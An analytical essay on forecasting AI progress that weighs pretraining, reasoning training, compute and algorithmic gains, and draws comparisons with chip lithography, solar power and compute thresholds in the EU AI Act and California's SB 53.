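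Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and comparing loss with capability. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It includes many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, notes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

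| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of its better pretraining, but 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

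The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it published its training figures. It made its reasoning model, R1, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. According to the company's papers, training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and the reasoning training added about 150,000, or 5%. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140. The extra training therefore produced nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate, although R1 also needs more computing to answer each question.

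A forecaster who named larger pretraining runs as the driver of progress would therefore have been mostly wrong about OpenAI from 2023 to 2025. Aschenbrenner did better because he included letting models think for longer, as a form of what he called "unhobbling". But he treated unhobbling as an addition to two measurable sources and gave no annual rate for it.

The flat loss could hide some improvement after GPT-4, because GPT-4o and later models split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. TheZvi doubts this but agrees that it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The new tokens can't explain why o1 and o3 beat GPT-4o, since all three models came after the change. Pretraining methods may also have improved despite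 the flat loss, because a company can use better methods to make a cheaper model instead of a better one.

The timing of the acceleration fits the shift to reasoning, but can't show that the shift caused it. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The first date is five months before OpenAI released o1, though estimates of a turning point are seldom that exact. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch AI also warns that companies scaled up RL, made models write out their reasoning and used more computing power per answer within the same few months, so the data can't show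 which change mattered most.

### Pretraining improved again in 2026

Progress in pretraining then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws imply the opposite. They describe the loss as

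loss = L∞ + a × C^(−α),

where C is effective compute, L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, and a and α are constants. If g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of C, the loss falls each year by about

α × g × (loss − L∞).

As the loss approaches its floor, L∞, steady growth in compute lowers it more and more slowly. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the growth rate of compute, g, has to rise at least 7.1-fold.

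Whether ordinary scaling could produce this acceleration depends on how fast effective compute was growing before. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing fourfold a year until 2026, the new rate would have to be 4^7.1, or about 19,000-fold a year. No company could buy that much extra hardware, so nearly all of the acceleration would have to come from better algorithms or a flaw in the measurement. But if OpenAI had put its resources into reasoning and let effective compute for pretraining grow by only 30% a year, the new rate would be 1.3^7.1, or 6.4-fold a year, which increased spending and ordinary algorithmic progress could supply. OpenAI's chart has only dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see a version with training compute there instead, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

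Pachocki has also made a new forecast that ties capabilities to a model's loss. He reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. He thinks 2027 could bring many rapid advances in pretraining, like those seen recently in mathematics. Unlike most earlier forecasts, this one specifies a measured input, so it should be easier to check whether its mechanism was right.

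### Compute for one model and compute for a company

The strongest evidence that larger training runs are not the main driver of AI progress comes from Anthropic. Kaplan wrote that the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure covers RL as well as pretraining.

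This number is low compared with the forecast trend. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10²⁵ operations in early 2023. If compute grew fourfold each year from there, it would pass 10²⁶ in spring 2024 and reach about 3.6×10²⁷ by December 2026. Some 2026 frontier models therefore used less than a thirtieth of the compute that the trend implied for the largest runs, and no more than the trend had reached two years earlier.

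Sevilla and colleagues forecast the size of the largest training run in the world, not that of the typical frontier model, so this does not refute them. "Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, Anthropic was right in 2025 that much bigger models were coming.

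Other companies may also rely more on compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he has no access to their figures. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but its figure for its own models is a specific factual claim, and McCandlish said that revealing it put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

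Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above trend, and credited more compute and greater organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company said it had found no significant speed-up from using AI in its research. A month later, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. Companies know far more than outsiders about why their models improve, but a company's explanation can change within weeks.

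Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is compatible with small training runs, because a company uses most of its compute for other things. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. By a rough calculation, training one model with 10²⁶ operations would cost less than 2% of Anthropic's spending in that quarter. An Nvidia H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training and costs around $2 an hour to rent, so the training run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

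The rest goes to answering customers' questions, generating training data and running experiments. Experiments matter most here because researchers use them to find better algorithms. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It links the rise to coding agents, but says that its available compute had also "grown significantly" and that compute is one limit on progress.

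"Algorithms dominated" and "compute dominated" may describe the same events. If researchers need ever more experiments to find each improvement, algorithmic progress would slow when the supply of chips stopped growing, even if no single model needed more chips. But progress would continue if researchers could find the same improvements with small experiments or by thinking harder. Kaplan's figures for finished models can't distinguish these cases. A forecaster needs to know what share of a company's compute goes to experiments and how quickly discoveries would slow without more of it.

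### How far AI fits the pattern

AI fits the pattern best between 2023 and 2025. Many people expected larger pretraining runs to drive progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved, but capabilities kept rising because reasoning training drove progress instead. Pretraining later recovered, so it looks more like EUV, which arrived late, than like 157-nanometre light, which never worked.

AI differs from chip printing in two other respects. First, chipmakers met their 2010 target with immersion, which was not among the options listed in the roadmap, whereas forecasters had discussed all the main sources of AI progress by 2024, though they were wrong or vague about how much each would contribute. Second, the headline measure of AI progress departed from its earlier trend. The chip roadmap was accurate to within about two years over fifteen, but METR's original trend was more than a year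 too slow within a year of publication. It is therefore too generous to say that most AI forecasts from this period got the trend right, since they correctly predicted continued progress but misjudged its speed.

Secrecy could prevent a fair score for Epoch AI's forecast of the number of models above 10²⁶ operations. The forecast gives a clear quantity and date, which most of the famous predictions did not, but most leading companies keep their true compute figures secret for competitive reasons. If public estimates are often too high, someone could confirm the forecast by counting models that never reached that threshold. Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit for most of its models but no total for any particular one.

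If companies published the training compute for each model, split between pretraining and RL, outsiders would know how much went into each. These figures would not fully separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms, because the two interact. To separate them, a company would have to train models with both its old and its new methods at several scales. If the new method saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, the two contributions could be measured separately. If it helped only large models, part of its benefit would depend on having the compute to train them. Davidson suspects that companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish such data.

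## What does a wrong mechanism cost when the trend is right?

People who only use a technology can often ignore how it works. A company that bought computers in 2010 got memory chips about as dense as the 2001 roadmap had forecast, and it didn't matter to the company that manufacturers had made them by shining light through water. But suppliers, investors and lawmakers often have to commit to a mechanism years in advance. If they choose the wrong one, they can lose a great deal of money or write a rule that misses its target, even when the trend forecast is right.

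### X-ray printing

Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) put spending on X-ray printing at about $1 billion over the previous 15 years. The total was probably higher, since Henderson reported that IBM alone had spent more. Webre's 1990 study for the US Congress, *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, estimated that federal agencies were spending another $25 million to $30 million a year. IBM wanted government and industry to invest $300 million between 1988 and 1994.

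Webre reported that most American chipmakers were unconvinced. They thought optical printing would last until after 2000, and they disliked the cost and risk of using X-rays instead. A factory would need a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that gives off X-rays. The synchrotron would cost $20 million to $25 million, and the 16 exposure machines would cost $2 million each. Pipes, shielding and the building would bring the total to about $80 million. If the synchrotron broke down, the whole factory would soon stop.

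*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT eventually gave up on X-ray lithography because they could not solve the problems with its masks. According to Solid State Technology, IBM's synchrotron in New York State became fully operational in early 1992, and the industry's X-ray consortium expired in September 1997. A German start-up that hoped to sell synchrotrons had closed by 1990 without finding a buyer.

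Hampshire Instruments, a small New York company, worked with the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas on a cheaper X-ray source powered by lasers. The US government funded half of the $1.9 million project, and the partners expected a market of more than $1.5 billion by 1994. *Hampshire Instruments, Inc*, a review of the project, records that they completed every planned task. But Hampshire could not raise enough money to survive and closed in April 1993, and McDonnell Douglas's laser-diode business collapsed with it.

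X-ray research was fairly cheap insurance for the chip industry as a whole. A billion dollars over 15 years is $67 million a year, and the industry's annual sales had passed $130 billion by 1997. If optical printing had stopped at 0.25 micrometres, as many experts expected, X-rays might have kept the trend going. In a talk reported by SemiWiki, William Siegle, who spent his career in chipmaking, later called that expectation the main reason X-ray printing failed. Hampshire had only one route, whereas a large chipmaker could fund several and lose little when one failed.

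### 157-nanometre light

Intel dropped 157-nanometre printing from its plans in May 2003, after toolmakers had spent an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars on it. "We wanted to use [157 nm] very badly," Intel's Peter Silverman said in *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003). But an unexpected flaw in the lens crystals had delayed the technology by 6 to 12 months, and Intel needed machines for development work by the end of 2004 to start production in 2007. It decided to get more out of its 193-nanometre machines instead.

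Intel was a customer, so it could change its plans fairly cheaply. Its suppliers had more difficulty, though some coped much better than others. *半導体 R&D システムのオープン化* (東川, 2013) compares the Dutch company ASML with Canon. ASML had more than ten firm orders for 157-nanometre machines and was discussing about twenty more, but it persuaded customers to take 193-nanometre machines instead. It had delivered a prototype in April 2003 to the Belgian research centre IMEC, which removed it after a few months of use. Heavy use of public research money limited the losses of ASML and its partners.

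Canon delivered its prototype to a Japanese consortium in July 2004, a month after SEMATECH abandoned the technology. The consortium kept using the machine, so Canon had to support it for more than three years after IMEC scrapped its own. Canon had also planned to invest over $40 million in a subsidiary that grew the lens crystals, and crystals that large had no other use. Canon later dropped out of immersion printing, while ASML came to hold about 80% of the market.

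The 157-nanometre bet explains only part of this. Nikon saw the promise of immersion early and contributed the key idea of keeping water only under the lens, but it lost to ASML too. According to 東川, ASML gained an advantage by lending more experimental machines to customers, who helped it remove defects. The financial crisis and a strong yen then hurt both Japanese companies.

Giving up on a mechanism too early can also be expensive. Intel approved a $200 million investment in EUV in 1992, and the first products with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. In 2005 Pease called it irrational to keep pursuing EUV and saw no prospect of replacing optical printing within a decade. His ten-year forecast was right, but a toolmaker that followed his reasoning would have missed a market in which ASML is now the only supplier and a machine reportedly cost $350 million in 2023.

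### Solyndra

The Californian company Solyndra, founded in 2005, made solar modules from thin films that contained no crystalline silicon. Refined silicon was scarce at the time, and in 2008 its price passed $400 a kilogram. Solyndra's modules were complicated and expensive to make, so they could compete only if silicon modules stayed expensive. Private investors put in about $1 billion, and in 2009 the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan.

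Then new refineries opened, and by the end of 2011 the price of silicon had fallen to about $30 a kilogram. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, and about 1,100 people lost their jobs. Federal investigators later found that the company had misled the government about its sales contracts.

An investor who predicted in 2008 that solar power would become much cheaper would have been right, but could still have lost everything on Solyndra, an American maker of thin-film modules. The faster prices fell, the sooner the company would fail. Knowing that silicon would win most of the market would not have been enough to tell which companies would fail, since First Solar, which is also American and made thin-film modules, survived because its modules were cheap to make.

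### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers face a similar problem when identifying the most powerful AI models. They need a measurable stand-in for "dangerous," so several laws use training compute. The two best-known are the European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
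| Main duties above it | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Publish a report at release and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| Other criteria | The model's capabilities, users and other features | Annual revenue above $500 million defines a large developer |
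| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, subject to objections from Parliament and member states | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them, but its developer can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

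Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

As of early December 2026, the EU figure appears unchanged since the Act passed. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, dealt mainly with other problems, such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's 2026 priorities included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers'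 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. California's law calls for its first expert review by January 2027, so that process has had little time to change the figure there.

### When methods improve but compute does not

Suppose a certain capability requires C₀ operations today and training methods become a times as efficient each year. After t years it will require

C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of a from 3 to 60. The table starts with a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today.

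| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7×10²⁴ | 2.8×10²² | 7 months |

If progress is sixfold a year, in little more than a year a model below the EU threshold will be as capable as one that barely crosses the California threshold today.

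This has already happened with DeepSeek's R1. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives

6 × 37×10⁹ × 14.8×10¹² ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ operations.

R1's training, including its reasoning training, used about a third of the compute set as the EU threshold. The original GPT-4 used about twice the threshold, yet R1 was clearly more capable. The Commission could designate a model like R1 as posing systemic risk, but its developer would not have to report it on the basis of compute.

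The California threshold has the same problem, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 would not require a release report for those models, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A company that kept all its models just below the threshold would escape all the law's duties.

Extra computing after training widens the gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions. In its example, a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or try many times. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model or reuse parts of an existing one. The researcher Sara Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level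 Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

How to correct the threshold depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to cover any model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. To match the capabilities that 10²⁵ operations produced in December 2023, the EU would have needed to lower it to about 4×10²³ by December 2026 if efficiency grew threefold a year, or 5×10²² if it grew sixfold. The second figure is below the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The law would then cover many small developers.

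If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, its compute threshold may need to rise. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models could soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and many of them will be far from the frontier. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ makes sense if larger training runs are driving progress. But if better methods are driving it, the higher threshold would miss some of the most advanced models. A regulator who knew only that capabilities were rising would not know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

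### The case for counting compute anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds, such as the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, see them as a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins but can test its capabilities only afterwards. The calculation also leaves less room for argument than a judgment about danger. And a threshold exempts most universities and small companies, because they can't afford enough compute to reach it. At the rental prices used earlier for Anthropic, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million.

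An imperfect filter can also be acceptable if regulators correct its mistakes. Under the EU Act, developers can contest a false alarm, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses. Designating a missed model is harder, because officials first have to notice it, and by then the developer may have released it. If open models are dangerous, that delay is a serious weakness, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

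*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting a company's total compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments. This is a better argument for monitoring companies and large data centres than for a threshold on individual models. But *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

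### What regulators could measure instead

The most direct alternative is to test capabilities, which would catch a dangerous model however it was made. But a poor test can miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools, and the results arrive after the developer has built the model. A regulator could require testing at several points during training, though this would mean more work for everyone.

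Another option is to include inference in the measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of logarithms, which has the form

score = w₁ × log(training compute) + w₂ × log(inference compute).

With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another model's compute would get the same score if it used 100 times as much compute for inference. This handles the example in *Beyond Training*, but someone has to choose the weights, and the right ones probably differ between tasks and change as methods improve. Users also decide how long a model runs, so its developer cannot know its final score before release.

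Regulators could also apply the rules to companies with large research budgets, which would cover Anthropic no matter how little compute each of its models needed. SB 53 already uses revenue in this way, but only for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A rule based on spending alone would not depend on that compute threshold, but it could miss a small company that cheaply adapts a powerful open model. Regulators would cover more cases if they used spending to decide which companies to watch and capability tests to decide which models need safeguards than if they used either alone.

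### Decisions that need only the trend

Some decisions do not depend on the mechanism. A hospital planning its computer storage in 2004 needed to know when genome sequencing would become cheap, but it did not need to know whether nanopores or another method would make it so. Likewise, people who have to prepare for an AI capability but have no part in building it can often ignore how it will be achieved.

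Suppose a bank thinks its old software will be unsafe once AI models can complete a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, and it needs 18 months to replace the software. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours in early March 2026, so reaching 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches 160 hours in July 2027, and the bank needs to start by January 2026. If it doubles every 196 days, it reaches 160 hours in March 2028, and the bank needs to start by September 2026. Even at the slower rate and starting from the bottom of METR's error range, 5.3 hours, the bank can wait only until April 2027.

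If the trend continues, these dates are the same whether the improvement comes from larger training runs, better algorithms or longer reasoning. But the bank would need to know more about the mechanism to judge who might attack it. Few criminals will at first be able to afford models that reach 160 hours only by using enormous amounts of computing on each task, but many more will if a cheap training method produces the same result.

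## Can knowledge of the mechanism show when a trend will bend?

The bank's dates assume that time horizons keep doubling at a steady pace. The bank can wait if growth is about to slow, but it may already be late if growth is about to speed up. Forecasters look for such bends by fitting curves to the data or by working out what drives the trend. Curves fitted to early data have given some conspicuous false alarms. Knowing the mechanism has helped forecasters when it revealed a fixed limit, but it has misled those who mistook current practice for a limit.

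### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

An exponential curve that starts at Q₀ and grows at rate r follows

E(t) = Q₀ × e^(rt).

A logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling K follows

Q(t) = K / (1 + (K/Q₀ − 1) × e^(−rt)).

If the start is far below the ceiling, the gap between the two curves is simple:

(E − Q) / E ≈ Q / K.

So when the logistic curve reaches 5% of its ceiling, it is about 5% below the exponential. The table follows a time horizon that starts at one hour, and the exponential doubles every period.

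| Periods | Exponential (hours) | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods the two logistic curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. If a measurement can be off by 20%, the gap is no larger than the error until the quantity reaches a fifth of its ceiling. Averaging many measurements removes some of the error, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same points, and a slightly lower rate looks much like an approaching ceiling.

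Small changes in analysis can also bend a trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. An S-curve fitted after that correction could have quite a different ceiling from one fitted before it.

The unit of measurement may have produced a bend in the other direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to compare how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may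 explain some of the apparent acceleration before early 2025, when the best model reached 50 minutes. It explains later growth less well, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

A forecaster can do much better if they can work out the ceiling from something other than the curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, which can't infect more people than there are. In the simplest model, each case causes R new cases when nobody is immune, and the number of people currently infected stops growing once the share still susceptible falls to 1/R. If R is 2, that happens when half the population has caught the disease. Epidemiologists can estimate R from the first weeks of an outbreak and look up the population, so they can roughly predict the peak while cases are still doubling. AI forecasters have no known equivalent of the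 population figure.

### The Wharton paper

In February 2026, a team from Wharton argued that AI capabilities were not growing exponentially. The team fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the curve had already passed its inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest. The machine-learning conference ICML later published a version of this work as *Position* (2026).

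On a logistic curve, the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling. The longest horizon METR had measured by mid-January was about five hours. A logistic curve that roughly fit that measurement and had already passed its inflection point would therefore level off below about ten hours.

METR had fitted its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% error counted equally for every model. The Wharton team fitted its S-curve by minimising squared errors in hours. A 10% error for a model with a five-hour horizon is 60 times as large in hours as a 10% error for one with a five-minute horizon, so it counts 3,600 times as much when squared. The few most recent models therefore almost entirely determined the curve.

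The team also built a second forecasting model with an explicit mechanism, in which an AI model's overall capability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested their forecasting models only on the data used to fit them, and that they needed more evidence that the two abilities multiply.

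Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, above the implied ceiling of ten. The margin of error extended down to 5.3 hours, so the estimate alone could not refute the S-curve. But Cotra points out that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published results from a set with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is four times the 10-hour ceiling implied by the projected slowdown. The comparison is inexact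 because the tasks changed, but that change would have to account for a very large difference for the projection to hold.

The ICML version repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed. It also says the goal was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, since more than one curve could fit the data, but it does not make the predicted plateau more accurate.

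The team identified two real sources of growth but got the bend in the trend wrong. Reasoning had driven much of the recent progress, while OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for almost three years. But pretraining then sped up, which a model in which basic ability was levelling off could not have predicted.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of companies' computing budgets, so they could expand it much faster than the budgets themselves. If it starts at 5% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the budget grows fourfold, its share reaches 100% in a little over three years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The post predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November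 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but the forecast runs through 2027.

### Flat projections for solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly made a similar error in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, which projects how much solar power the world will install. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra in which edition after edition projects that yearly installations will level off, while actual installations keep growing.

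In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA's main scenario put the total for 2030 at 244. The world passed that figure in 2016, fourteen years early. The scenario implied average additions of

(244 − 23) / 21 ≈ 10.5 gigawatts a year,

only slightly more than the seven or eight gigawatts added in 2009. Capacity would have kept rising, but in nearly equal yearly steps.

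The IEA replies that its scenarios show what would follow from stated assumptions and are not forecasts. Its main 2009 scenario assumed that governments would introduce no new policies. Solar panels were then too expensive to compete in most places without subsidies, so installations could plausibly have stayed nearly flat under that assumption. A critic who scores the scenario as the agency's best guess is therefore judging a claim that the agency did not make.

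This defence is only partly convincing. Cheaper panels made subsidies cheaper, which encouraged more governments to offer them, and the extra demand helped manufacturers cut costs again. The IEA's main scenario held policy fixed, so it left out part of the process that drove growth. Planners also need a central estimate, and many used this scenario as one. The IEA was right that solar power depended on policy, but readers could not use its scenario to predict a slowdown unless they also expected policy to stay the same.

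### Why a trend might bend upwards

Forecasters can also miss an acceleration. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) argued that extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent but badly for tasks it can't do at all. If every model scores close to zero on a test, the scores contain almost no information about when models will pass it.

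Erdil mentions a table of what AI could do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. The economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had argued in 2013 that computers would do best at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. Language models now perform many tasks for which nobody has written rules.

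The same problem affects economic forecasts. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would pay for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on those tasks would fall by about 15%, which raises their productivity by 17.6%:

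0.046 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%.

Every input describes AI as it was at the time. If later models could affect 60% of tasks and it were profitable to automate 80% of those, the same formula would give more than 8%.

Erdil's examples all come from forecasters who expected too little, but some forecasters have expected too much, such as those who thought driverless cars would be common by 2020. Erdil's argument is also mainly about the range of tasks AI will be able to do, so it does not imply that any existing trend line will become steeper.

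AI's contribution to AI research could make existing trends steeper. If AI doubles the speed of research once, a trend becomes twice as steep but stays straight. It keeps getting steeper only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

There is some evidence of a speed-up. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

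A small experiment is consistent with this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

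This was a pilot with only one task, and research includes much else. If such work takes up half of a project's time and the rest does not get any faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.8) ≈ 1.3 times.

The other half would include experiments that have to wait for chips. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up, which is another reason for caution.

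In its study of capability trends, Epoch AI tried to determine what kind of acceleration had occurred. For each measure of capability, it fitted eight types of curve to the early data, tested them on later data, then added another observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several continuously accelerating curves also did well. The data therefore support faster growth, but can't show whether growth sped up once or began to accelerate continuously. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test was not designed to detect an S-curve.

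### How AI 2027 combined a trend with a feedback loop

The best-known forecast of a continuing acceleration is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also published a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any programming task the company's best engineers could, but much faster and more cheaply.

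The simpler version of the model started from the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time, which was about 15 minutes, and assumed an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. One variant kept the doubling time constant. In another, which received a weight of 40% to 45%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

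t = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

As n grows, t approaches T/α, which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever horizon it starts from.

One of the two main forecasters estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks of human work, and the other estimated ten years. The table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon from a start of 15 minutes.

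| Required time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

With a constant doubling time, the disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast time by more than two years. On the accelerating curve, it changes the time by only eight months, so the choice of curve matters more than the choice of milestone. The model also included a speedup of AI research by AI, which shortened all these times further.

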